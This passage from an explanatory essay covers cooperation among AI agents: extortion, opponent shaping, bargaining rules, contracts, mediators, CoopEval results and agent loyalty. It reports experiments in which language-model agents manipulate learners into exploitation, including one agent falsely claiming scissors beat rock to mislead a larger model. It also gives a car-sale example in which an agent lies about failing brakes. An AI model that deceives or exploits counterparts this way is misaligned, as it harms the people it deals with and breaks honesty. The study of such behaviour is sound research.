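Training on the sum of rewards worked best when both players had the same training. But the resulting agent kept giving to greedy partners because it had never encountered one during training. A greedy partner would have earned almost as much by cooperating, yet its greed reduced the cooperative agent's payoff by almost two-thirds. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gained less from cooperation but were better protected against greedy partners. Greed also earned less than cooperation against these agents, since a greedy partner earned 30.0 and another agent trained with Advantage Alignment earned 41.6.

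A developer who controls every agent in an environment should therefore prefer the sum of rewards. It can also be the better choice among strangers, depending on how many are greedy. If all the partners that are not greedy are copies of the agent, the sum of rewards is better until about half of all partners are greedy, according to the figures in the table. But partners can change, and an agent that never retaliates does nothing to discourage them from becoming greedy.

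The other games gave similar results. In Split No-Comm, Advantage Alignment agents earned 109.8 with copies of themselves, compared with 82.5 for greedy pairs. Against an agent that always asked for everything, they earned 82.0, while an unconditional cooperator earned 68.3. In the prisoner's dilemma, they earned 2.96 points a round with copies of themselves, but 1.0 when the researchers removed only the added term from the training.

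Piche and colleagues also trained new agents to do as well as possible against a fixed partner. A 7-billion-parameter agent learned to take most of the gains in Trust-and-Split when playing against OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this. A new agent trained against an Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate instead.

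The method is not yet reliable. Two of the eight training runs with Qwen produced greedy agents, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo3 7B, broke down into malformed text. The models are also small by current standards. The successful agents were not always fair. In Trust-and-Split, they earned 44.9 while the cooperative agent earned 37.1, because a partner that never retaliates gives them little reason to share equally.

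### Extortion

An agent can encourage cooperation and still keep most of the gains for itself. In the example with m and q, the co-player learns to cooperate whenever m is above one half, so the agent does not have to return every act of cooperation. Suppose it never cooperates after a defection (c = 0) and returns only a share m of the co-player's cooperation. If the co-player cooperates in every round, their average payoffs are:

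| Share of cooperation returned (m) | Agent | Co-player | Extortion factor (χ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | No limit |

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, define extortion by the relation that such a policy enforces. In the standard game, where mutual defection pays 1, it is

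agent's payoff − 1 = χ · (co-player's payoff − 1), with χ above 1.

In a long game, the agent's gain over mutual defection is χ times the co-player's, however the co-player plays. If the co-player cooperates in a share q of rounds, in any pattern, the agent cooperates in a share mq. The agent then gains (2 − m)q and the co-player gains (2m − 1)q, so the ratio of their gains depends only on m. The co-player can reduce both gains by defecting, but it cannot change their ratio.

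Press and Dyson distinguish two kinds of co-player. One that only adjusts its policy to raise its own score will learn to cooperate fully, which also maximizes the extortioner's score. They simulated such a learner ten times against an extortioner with a factor of 5, and it learned to cooperate fully every time. A co-player that understands what the extortioner is doing can refuse to cooperate, which lowers both scores, in the hope of a better offer. But if the extortioner will never change its policy, refusing only makes the co-player worse off.

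People can also give in to extortion. In the experiments in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against extortionate and generous programs. When the games were long enough and people knew they were playing a computer, they learned to cooperate about equally with both kinds. More than half of the extortionate programs eventually averaged a higher score than mutual cooperation would have given them. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that "unbending" strategies can instead lead to fairness and cooperation.

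When two extortioners with fixed strategies play each other, each returns only part of the other's cooperation, so cooperation dies out and both end up with just 1 point a round. The outcome can be different if both players are still learning.

### From mutual extortion to cooperation

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents that did not calculate their effect on others' learning. Each game was a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. A learning agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a randomly chosen fixed policy. Each fixed policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. Nobody told the agent which kind of co-player it faced, so it had to work this out from the moves, as in type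 inference.

The learning agents came to cooperate with each other under two different training methods. To find out why, the researchers separated the process into three steps:

1. They trained an agent only against random fixed policies. It learned to identify its co-player during a game and switch to the best response. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the agent adapts to what it observes while the weights of its network stay the same.
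2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion. It used the first agent's tendency to adapt to push it into cooperating on unfair terms.
3. They let two of these extortioners play each other and continue learning. Within each game, each pushed the other towards more cooperation. Training then reinforced the change, and both became more cooperative from game to game.

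The formula for the co-player's payoff helps explain the third step. An extortioner keeps m above one half, so its co-player still gains by cooperating more. Two extortioners therefore give each other a reason to cooperate, but they can respond to it only if they can adapt.

Weis and colleagues then removed parts of the training to see which were necessary. In one version, the agents knew from the start whether their co-player was a learner or a fixed policy, and if it was a fixed policy, they also knew its exact parameters. In another version, they trained only against another learning agent. Both versions ended in mutual defection. Agents that do not have to identify their co-players have no reason to learn to adapt during a game, and if they do not adapt, other agents cannot shape their learning.

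The result may matter for language models, which learn from many kinds of text and already adapt to what they read. But these agents were small networks playing a single game. The game also ended after round 100, and perfectly rational players who knew this would defect throughout. Weis and colleagues used the fixed length to approximate an endless game and expected their networks to treat it as one, but a more capable agent might count the rounds and defect.

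Extortioners also do not always end up cooperating. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, agents played Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. A driver who swerves alone loses out, but both do worst if neither swerves. Agents trained with two methods to exploit naive learners kept going straight. The researchers' own agent would not swerve for them either, so they mostly crashed into each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same agent took advantage of naive learners but cooperated almost perfectly with copies of itself, which it had played against for part of its training.

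### Shaping a language model

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested whether one language model can shape another's learning just by playing against it. They used a method called ShapeLLM and two copies of Google's small Gemma 2 2B model. The ordinary learner updated its weights after each episode of 20 rounds to raise its own payoff. The shaper updated only after five episodes, to raise its total payoff across all of them, so it could learn from how its moves changed the learner. The shaper had no access to the learner's weights and received only the latest moves and a count of earlier results.

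The researchers tested five games. In matching pennies, one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. In a stag hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but a player who hunts stag alone gets less than one who hunts hare. The last row shows a prisoner's dilemma in which the shaper received an extra reward for mutual cooperation.

| Game | Two ordinary learners, each | Shaper | Ordinary learner with a shaper |
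|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with extra reward | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The result in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma is worse for the learner than extortion in Press and Dyson's sense. Their extortioner has to leave a cooperative partner at least slightly better off than mutual defection would. Here, the learner got 0.10 points a round, although it could have got at least 1 by always defecting. The shaper began by cooperating often, then cut back sharply, held steady for a while to keep the learner cooperating, and finally almost stopped cooperating.

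The same method worked in the stag hunt, where pairs with a shaper consistently learned to hunt stag, whereas about 90% of pairs without one settled for hare. Choosing a good objective for the shaper was difficult, however. When the researchers rewarded it for the sum of both players' payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, it learned to cooperate while the other player defected.

The experiment's conditions favoured the shaper, because the learner retrained every 20 rounds on games against a single partner. Most deployed models do not update their weights that often. But a developer may later train a model on records of its interactions, and whoever took part in those interactions could then influence what it learns.

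### Encouragement or manipulation

An agent that interacts repeatedly with a learner can hardly avoid teaching it something. The learner finds that it gains from exploiting an agent that always cooperates, and that it doesn't gain from cooperating with one that always defects. It therefore seems reasonable for an agent to consider what its behaviour teaches, as a shop does when it offers a discount to returning customers. Shaping can also benefit everyone, as in the stag hunt, where the learner's payoff tripled. An agent that refused to shape others would often leave them stuck in mutual defection.

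The opposing case is that shaping works whether or not the result is good for the learner. ShapeLLM produced both the stag hunt result and the exploitation in the prisoner's dilemma, and only the game differed. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes a method for influencing co-players' beliefs, in which the agent's reward determines whether it moves those beliefs towards cooperation, concealment or confusion. Press and Dyson note that a player can fix the other's average score anywhere between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. By varying that score, the player could reward any habit it likes. A learner that simply follows its rewards cannot tell whether someone has arranged them for its benefit.

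A practical test would combine three checks.

Lee and colleagues have a way to test whether an agent is shaping its co-player. Their agent's changing policy led a naive learner to cooperate in 92.9% of rounds by the end, while the agent cooperated in only 16.4%. When they replayed the games with the agent using its final policy from the first match onwards, the learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds. The learner was therefore responding to how the agent's policy changed over time, not just to its final policy.

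The second check is whether the co-player is better off, by its own payoffs, than it would have been without the shaping. Lee and colleagues' naive learner fails this check. Mutual defection gave each player 1 point in their game, but the learner received at most about 0.63 points at the final rates of cooperation.

The third is whether the co-player would behave the same way if it knew the agent's whole policy, including how the agent would respond to a change. Encouragement should still work in that case, because it gives the co-player a real reason to act as it does. Manipulation depends on the co-player not knowing the policy or not being able to use what it knows.

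| Case | Co-player's payoff without and with shaping | Would an informed co-player still cooperate? |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat in the standard game | 1 and 2 | Yes, if the game is likely to continue |
| ShapeLLM in the stag hunt | 1.30 and 3.96 | Yes, because its partner hunts stag |
| ShapeLLM in the prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 0.10 | No, because defecting would earn at least 1 |
| Extortion with a factor of 2 in the standard game | 1 and 1.6 | Yes, unless refusing might win better terms |

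The test is harder to apply to people, because an evaluator would have to estimate their payoffs by inferring what they want. It also covers only the effect on the co-player. Two sellers that teach each other to keep prices high would both pass, although their customers lose, so an evaluator should also ask who else the shaping affects.

Extortion is the hardest case, because it can pass all three checks. The extortioner does not have to hide anything, and its co-player does better than under mutual defection. Extortion seems wrong because the extortioner takes twice as much of the gain as its co-player. A co-player that knows this is deciding whether to accept an offer as well as learning from its rewards, and it may be able to bargain for a better offer.

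## Bargaining, contracts, mediators and norms

A co-player that recognises extortion can refuse to cooperate until it gets better terms. The terms it can expect depend partly on how well each side would do without a deal.

### Fallbacks and gains from agreement

Suppose Ana and Ben can use a shared computer for 10 hours in total, but only if they agree on how to divide the time. Otherwise, Ana can get 4 hours elsewhere and Ben can get 1. These fallbacks are the disagreement point, the pair of payoffs that the actors receive if bargaining fails. An agreement therefore creates a total gain of 10 − 4 − 1 = 5 hours.

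Self-interest alone does not determine how they split this gain. Suppose each demands a number of hours, and they get what they ask for only if the demands add up to 10 or less. Ana's best response is to ask for 5 hours if she expects Ben to insist on 5, and for 8 if she expects him to insist on 2. Any division of the 10 hours that gives Ana between 4 and 9 is a Nash equilibrium. If the two have different equilibria in mind, their demands may add up to more than 10, which leaves both with their fallbacks.

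The Nash bargaining solution selects one division. It maximises the product of the actors' gains over their fallbacks:

(Ana's hours − 4) × (Ben's hours − 1).

If Ana gets x hours, the product of their gains is (x − 4)(9 − x), which is largest at x = 6.5. Ana then gets 6.5 hours and Ben gets 3.5, so each gains 2.5 hours over their fallback. A product of payoffs needs a meaningful zero point, and the fallbacks provide it.

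Nash proved that, if actors can also agree to choose between deals by lottery, only this solution meets four conditions:

- No other agreement is better for one actor and at least as good for the other.
- Actors in identical positions get identical payoffs.
- Changing the units or the zero point of an actor's payoffs does not change the agreement.
- Removing an agreement that the rule would not have chosen does not change its choice.

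Selfish actors may also reach roughly this division by haggling. In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's model, two actors take turns proposing how to split a gain that shrinks after each refusal. If it shrinks by 10% each time, the actor who proposes first gets about 53% of it in equilibrium. This share approaches half as the loss from each refusal approaches zero.

### Other ways to divide the gain

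The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each actor the same fraction of the most it could gain. In the example, Ana and Ben could each gain at most 5 hours, so the result is again 6.5 hours for Ana and 3.5 for Ben. If Ben's work can fill only 4 hours, his maximum gain falls to 3 hours, and the solution divides the total gain 5 to 3. Ana then gets 7.125 hours and Ben gets 2.875. The Nash solution stays at 6.5 and 3.5 because it already gave Ben less than 4 hours.

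It may seem odd that Ben loses time because of an option he would not have used, but the Nash solution has an odd feature too. Suppose two actors with fallbacks of zero can earn 75 points each, or 100 for one and nothing for the other, or any mixture of these deals. Both solutions choose 75 each. Then a new deal becomes available that gives the first actor 100 and the second 70. For any payoff to the first actor, the second can now get at least as much as before, yet the Nash solution switches to the new deal and lowers the second actor's payoff from 75 to 70. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution mixes deals to give both about 77. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) compares several such rules and finds that each has some attractive properties and lacks others.

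The coco value, short for "cooperative–competitive value", applies when two actors can make binding agreements and pay each other. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011) works it out for this game:

| | Column player chooses left | Column player chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Row player chooses top | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| Row player chooses bottom | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

The calculation splits the game into two parts. In the cooperative part, each player receives the average of the two players' payoffs, which is highest at bottom left, at (600 + 80) / 2 = 340. In the competitive part, each player receives half the difference between its own payoff and the other's. The row player does best by choosing bottom and the column player limits its loss by choosing right, so the row player receives (300 − 100) / 2 = 100 and the column player receives −100. Adding the parts gives 440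 for the row player and 240 for the column player. To get these payoffs, they play bottom left and the row player pays the column player 160.

In the standard game, neither player has a competitive advantage, so the coco value is 2 each. For Ana and Ben, it is 5 + 1.5 = 6.5 hours and 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 hours, the same as before. But the coco value also depends on threats. Suppose Ana could block Ben's fallback by giving up half an hour of her own. The fallbacks would then be 3.5 and 0 hours, and the coco value would become 6.75 and 3.25 hours, so Ana would gain a quarter of an hour without having to carry out the threat.

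### Whether a strong fallback deserves a reward

All three rules give Ana more because she needs the deal less. The political philosopher John Rawls rejected this as a basis for justice. He required a fair agreement to eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time (quoted in Otsuka 2025, *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*). If Ana can get 4 hours elsewhere only because her family owns a computer, it is hard to see why she should also get more time on the shared one.

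Fallbacks still matter, because Ana has no reason to accept less than 4 hours. Someone who sees morality as an arrangement for mutual advantage can argue that everyone will keep to the terms voluntarily only if the terms reflect bargaining power. But this argument supports only giving each person at least their fallback. An equal split of 5 hours each gives both of them more than that. The equal split would fail only if one of them could get more than 5 hours elsewhere.

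Rewarding actors for better fallbacks also affects what they do before they bargain. Under the Nash solution, Ana gets an extra half-hour for every hour she adds to her fallback, and another half-hour for every hour she removes from Ben's. She may therefore work on alternatives she never intends to use, or on making Ben more dependent on her. It seems reasonable for a system to treat fallbacks as the least that others will accept, and to give actors no credit for fallbacks they improved by threatening someone else.

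### When fair-minded agents disagree

Ana and Ben could avoid conflict by agreeing on a rule in advance. AI agents from different companies may meet without having done so. Stastny and colleagues call the resulting problem normative disagreement, meaning that agents apply different principles for choosing among mutually beneficial outcomes. They illustrate it with a game in which two agents gain only if they make the same choice:

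| | Column agent chooses B | Column agent chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| Row agent chooses B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row agent chooses S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

An agent that maximises the total payoff chooses B, because 5 is more than 4. An agent that maximises the lower of the two payoffs chooses S, because 2 is more than 1. An agent that maximises the product of the payoffs would prefer both agents to follow the same coin toss, which gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, a product of 4.5. If one agent maximises the total and the other maximises the lower payoff, they choose differently and both get nothing.

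This can happen even when neither agent is selfish. Suppose the row agent cares most about the worst-off and the column agent cares most about the total. Each then chooses the option that is better for the other, and both still get 0.

Impartial rules give different answers in the game above, but they agree in some other conflicts of interest. If the two good outcomes had payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), every impartial rule would lead to a fair coin toss. Impartiality can also rule out some outcomes in unequal games. If the choice were between (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial rule would favour the second outcome.

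Stastny and colleagues tested this with LOLA agents and with a version of Lerer and Peysakhovich's reciprocating agent that could pursue any chosen measure of welfare. In the prisoner's dilemma and the original Coins game, agents trained separately usually cooperated. In a repeated version of the game above and in an unequal coin game, they did slightly worse than agents trained together when they used the same measure of welfare, and much worse when they used different measures. In the unequal coin game, some agents mistook a partner's attempt to be fair for defection and punished it.

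As a remedy, the researchers gave agents a list of acceptable welfare measures. If an agent detected that its partner was merely following a different measure, it picked again from its list, and it punished only defection. Two such agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no measure in common.

This flexibility can be exploited. In the game above, a flexible column agent that meets a row agent committed to the highest total gets 1 point instead of 2. Each principal therefore has a reason to give its agent only the principle that benefits that side. If both do this, neither gets any points. Stastny and colleagues regard this trade-off between robust cooperation and exploitability as fundamental. Their agents also knew each other's payoffs. In practice, an agent without that knowledge might struggle to tell whether another agent is following a different principle or being greedy.

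### Making failed bargaining less costly

Actors that cannot agree on a division may still agree to make disagreement less harmful. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or give way. By default, the commissions use armies, because an armed country can always take advantage of an unarmed one. If both commissions demand the desert, the countries go to war.

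The countries could instead give their commissions new instructions, binding only if both countries adopt them. The commissions must leave the armies at home, but must treat a double demand as if it were as bad as war. The decision looks the same to them as before, so they should make the same choices. The countries' real payoffs are:

| What the commissions choose | With armies | With the new instructions |
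|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

This is a safe Pareto improvement. Whatever the commissions would have done, neither country is worse off, and both are better off if there would have been a war. The countries don't need to agree on who should get the desert or how likely war is. An ordinary compromise might fail because a country that expects its rival to back down has no reason to accept less than 2.

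The argument assumes that the commissions ignore options that are always worse than some other option, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption could fail for language-model agents if a change of wording affects their choices. It could also fail if a commission knows that it is now harmless for both sides to demand the desert and secretly uses that knowledge to demand it more often. The other country could then lose out.

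*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) applies the idea to agents whose programs respond to each other. The programs first work out what their default versions would do. If the outcome would be wasteful, they replace it with one that is better for both agents.

Payments allow more improvements of this kind. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use a version of Chicken in which the second player can also concede. Conceding gives the first player 8 and the second player 0, which is always worse for the second player than swerving. The players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and reveal their notes together. They also commit in advance to what they will actually do after each result:

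| What the notes say | Payoffs in ordinary Chicken | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| One dares | 5 for the darer, 1 for the other | 5 for the darer, 3 for the other |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For example, if only one player writes "dare", the other concedes. Together they earn 8 points, which a payment divides into 5 and 3. Each new payoff is halfway between the old payoff and 5, so the players' incentives keep the same structure and every result is at least as good for both as before.

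Outsiders can help when the players have no spare payoff to share. In ordinary Chicken without the option to concede, the players could agree that if both dare, they will pay 24 points to whoever holds a certificate instead of crashing, so a double dare still carries the same penalty. They sell the certificate to an outsider before play, and each keeps half the price whatever happens. If each dares one time in six, as in the equilibrium where both choose at random, the certificate pays out once in 36 games on average and is worth 24/36 = 0.67 points. The scheme works only if the buyer cannot influence the game and the players do not treat the price as a clue to each other's plans.

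Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine moves per player. Adding payments to the written-note method made safe improvements much more common and larger on average. But a game often has several safe improvements, and the players may disagree about which to use. Payments tend to make this disagreement harder to resolve because they can shift gains from one player to the other. The players therefore still have some bargaining to do, but if it fails, they are no worse off than in the original game.

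### Contracts

A contract can change the incentives that cause the conflict. Suppose both players in the standard game sign an agreement that a lone defector must pay a lone cooperator t points:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| System cooperates | 2, 2 | t, 3 − t |
| System defects | 3 − t, t | 1, 1 |

Against a cooperator, the system gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − t by defecting. Against a defector, it gets t by cooperating and 1 by defecting. If t is more than 1, cooperation is better in both cases, so both players cooperate and nobody has to pay. With t = 1.5, for instance, a lone defector and a lone cooperator would each get 1.5.

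Unlike a caring coefficient, the contract works between entirely selfish agents, and it also protects the cooperator. Both agents have a reason to sign, since each gets 2 with the contract and 1 without it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier theoretical work in which players could promise payments without the other's consent. Such promises do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, so a contract should take effect only once both players accept it.

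A contract that both players sign can still be a bad bargain for one of them. Suppose a contract sets t at 2 and also requires the co-player to pay the system 0.9 when both cooperate. Cooperation is still best for both, but the system gets 2.9 and the co-player only 1.1. The co-player may sign because 1.1 is more than its fallback of 1. The Nash bargaining solution would give both players 2 if each had a fallback of 1.

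Contracts also need someone to settle disputes, such as whether a delivery was late or a piece of code was good enough, and to penalize defectors. Not all value can be transferred, either. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of an object with sentimental value, which may be worth much less to whoever receives it.

### Mediators

A mediator is a third party that acts for the players who choose to delegate to it. Its plan is public. In the standard game, a suitable mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Each player can still choose its own move:

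| | Co-player delegates | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| System delegates | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| System cooperates | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| System defects | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Delegating to the mediator always earns the system more than cooperating directly. It never earns less than defecting, and it earns more if the co-player also delegates. The mediator makes no payments and doesn't have to punish anyone afterwards. It resembles the programs that cooperate only with matching programs, but the players don't have to reveal their code.

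However, everyone has to trust the mediator to follow its plan. A mediator that handles decisions for many actors may also gain a great deal of power over them. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, because a player who expects the other to defect gets 1 whether it delegates or not.

### Testing the mechanisms on language models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde et al., ICML 2026) compares repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts on the same models and games. It proves that all four can sustain any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game, provided repeated play is likely enough to continue and, for reputation, players can see a full enough history. Any large difference in results must therefore come from how the agents use the mechanisms.

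The experiments used four social dilemmas:

- The prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as the standard game.
- In the public goods game, three players could each put 1 unit into a pool, which grew by half and was shared equally. Each ended up with 1.5 if all contributed and 1 if none did.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers set prices from 2 to 5. If the prices matched, each seller earned that price. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earned the lower price plus 2, and the other earned the lower price minus 2. Undercutting drives both prices down to 2.
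- In the trust game, one player decided whether to invest more with another, who decided at the same time whether to share the returns. Each earned 10 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If the investor cooperated alone, it got nothing and the other player got 20.

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and tried every combination of models three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions. For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a plan, and the models voted on the proposals and then played under the winning plan.

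Without a mechanism, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost all the time, with or without reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but only about one time in five in the public goods game.

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. Mutual defection counts as 0% and full cooperation as 100%. In the last column, models that earned more became more common over 1,000 simulated steps.

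| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition with the same partner | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, showing a partner's own record | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% | Not measured |
| Reputation, also showing past partners' records | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% | Not measured |
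| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% | 100% |

Contracts and mediation worked best on average, but repetition did better than either in the trust game. Contracts had their largest advantage in the public goods game, where a player without one must influence two partners at once. Cooperation fell sharply when partners changed from round to round, even though the models had information about how a new partner had behaved. More information about past partners reduced cooperation further.

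Tewolde suggests that models may find some mechanisms easier to understand. A contract states the new incentives directly, and with mediation an agent only has to decide whether to delegate. With reputation, an agent has to interpret a history and predict what it means for the next round. The proposals were also often good. Contracts made cooperation at least as good as any other move, whatever the other players did, in 94% of cases in the public goods game and 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. In most games, at least one proposal won every player's approval for 70% to 90% of decisions.

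Without a mechanism, selection eliminated GPT-4o because its occasional cooperation lowered its earnings, and the remaining models defected against each other. With repetition, mediation or contracts, cooperative models earned more and spread. Part of the improvement under selection came from removing models that used the mechanisms badly. Under mediation, GPT-4o achieved only 24% of the possible gain because it often failed to delegate. The averages before selection are therefore more relevant to a platform that cannot exclude weak agents, and contracts have a clearer lead in those averages.

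Payoffs can also be unequal when their average is high. With contracts in the public goods game, Qwen earned 1.78 points on average, more than the 1.5 that full cooperation gives each player. Claude earned 0.85, less than if everyone had defected. These payoffs varied widely between runs, but Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts.

The ranking may change with other designs. Tewolde notes that the study tested only one or two versions of each mechanism, and that the voting procedure may have helped mediation and contracts. The models chose from a few clearly described moves, and none of the models is among the strongest now. The games also had no outsiders who could lose from the players' cooperation, as customers do when sellers agree to keep prices high.

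### Norms and conventions

Contracts and mediators would be impractical for every encounter on a busy street, so drivers rely on conventions such as keeping to one side of the road. If everyone else keeps left, keeping left is the best response, and likewise for keeping right. The choice of side is largely arbitrary, but once people have made it, a driver can pass thousands of others without knowing where any of them are going.

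Traffic lights do the same when interests conflict. Suppose two drivers meet at a crossing with the payoffs of ordinary Chicken, where "dare" means driving on. A light shows green to one driver at random and red to the other. The driver with the green light gets 5 by going, compared with 3 by stopping. The driver with the red light gets 1 by stopping, compared with −9 by going. Neither gains by disobeying, so the light creates a correlated equilibrium, in which each actor receives a signal and does best to follow it if the others follow theirs.

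Each driver gets 3 points on average and they never crash. Without the light, if both choose at random as in the earlier equilibrium, each averages 2.67 points and they crash once in 36 meetings. The light also treats the drivers equally over time, although it uses no information about them.

A signal cannot solve the standard game, because each player does better by defecting whatever the signal recommends. Stastny and colleagues explain that definitions of a norm usually include a rule about acceptable behaviour and sanctions for breaking it. Their formal version has three parts: policies that comply with the norm, a test for violations, and policies for punishing them. In the standard game, a fine of more than 1 point for every defection makes cooperation the best choice. If others notice only half of all defections, the fine must be more than 2 points. A norm is similar to a contract,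 except that it applies to newcomers who haven't signed anything.

Norms also reduce how much a system has to work out for itself. In their theory of appropriateness, Leibo and colleagues propose that people often decide what to do by asking what a person like them does in a situation like this one, instead of calculating everyone's payoffs. What is appropriate depends on the setting and the role. People behave differently with friends than at the office, and a comedy-writing assistant should behave differently from a customer-service agent. On this view, an AI system can coexist with people with differing values, as long as it learns what each setting requires and notices when people disapprove.

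### Unjust, local and missing norms

A norm can be stable and still be unjust. If one company's delivery robots always drive on and everyone else in town always gives way, the arrangement is an equilibrium in the game of Chicken. Anyone who refuses to give way risks a crash, so the arrangement can last even if most people resent it. A system that learns norms by watching people would learn this one too, and would help to keep it in place by following it.

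One reply is to treat norms as evidence of what others expect, not as proof of what is right. A system can check whether it could still defend a norm if the actors swapped places. A traffic light passes this test, but the robots' privilege fails it. A norm that passes may still be unjust, since impartial rules also conflict with each other. If a norm fails, the system has good reason to raise the matter with whoever can change it, because breaking the norm unilaterally may only cause accidents. But if the norm requires serious harm to someone, the system should refuse to take part, even if this makes coordination harder.

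Norms also vary from place to place. The language models that had learned American and Indian rules for emergency vehicles each followed a sensible norm, but together they usually blocked the road. A system can look for local signs, such as road markings and other drivers' behaviour, and switch between norms as Stastny and colleagues' flexible agents do. It then faces the same risk that someone will pretend to follow whichever norm suits them. The risk is small for driving on the left, where nobody gains from misleading others, but larger for dividing money. When money is being divided, the system should look for evidence that other people in the same place really follow the norm.

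Some situations have no norm. For example, when many AI agents began to share a job queue, there was no custom for how many requests were too many. An agent can reason from similar cases, such as how people take turns at a shared printer, but several analogies may fit. The other methods are most useful in such situations. An agent can ask what others need, leave some capacity free while it waits for an answer, and propose terms that all of them could accept. If the agents keep to those terms and object when someone breaks them, the terms may become a norm that later agents can follow without negotiating.

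## Whose interests count when an agent acts for someone

An agent that negotiates terms usually acts for a principal, who gains or loses by the result. Anyone else the agent affects is an outsider. Some outsiders are on the other side of the negotiation, and others, such as a seller's customers, take no part in it. Considering outsiders' interests can leave the principal with less money or time, so designers have to decide how much weight an agent may give them.

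### How loyal an agent should be

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sells a used car. The owner asks for $15,000 but would accept $12,000, and tells the agent to keep that minimum secret. Suppose the brakes are also failing, and the buyer asks about them.

A strictly loyal agent does whatever serves the owner best. It hides the owner's minimum price, and lies about the brakes if the lie is likely to work. An agent that weighs the owner's and the buyer's interests equally tells the truth about the brakes, and may accept a low price from a buyer who needs the money more than the owner does. An agent that is loyal within limits bargains hard and hides the minimum price, but does not lie about the brakes.

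The law on human agents gives some support to strict loyalty. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, notes that a user gives an agent private information and the authority to make binding commitments for them. In return, the law expects the agent to act for the principal's benefit, stay within its authority, keep confidences, and be candid and diligent. An agent that gives away part of its user's money without asking breaks that trust, however good the cause. It may also give the money to the wrong person, since a buyer who claims to be poor may be bluffing. But because of the duty of candour, even this legal tradition does not support lying about the brakes.

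Outsiders may have agents of their own, which supports strict loyalty when, for example, a buyer has an equally good agent. But nobody is negotiating for the diners who find no free table because someone's assistant has reserved them all. Strict loyalty can also destroy a lot of value for a small gain, as when an agent takes the only key to a workshop to save itself one step. And every user is an outsider in other people's dealings, so a rule that helps each user in their own negotiations may still leave users worse off overall.

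Loyalty within limits answers most of these objections, and it matches what we expect of a good lawyer or estate agent. Its weakness is that an agent can be honest and avoid serious harm while still taking nearly all the gains from a deal with a less capable counterpart.

### The same dilemma one level up

Even users who would like everyone's agents to be considerate have a reason to choose a selfish one. Suppose two users each pick an agent to play the standard game for them. A selfish agent always defects, and an agent with a caring coefficient above one half always cooperates. The users are then playing the standard game themselves when they choose their agents. Each does better with a selfish agent whatever the other picks, so both choose one and get 1 point instead of the 2 they would each get with caring agents.

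A user can sometimes escape by strategic delegation, which means choosing a representative partly for how others will respond to it. Suppose users can also pick a conditional agent, which inspects the other agent before play and cooperates unless that agent is selfish. The users' payoffs are then:

| | Other user picks caring | Other user picks conditional | Other user picks selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
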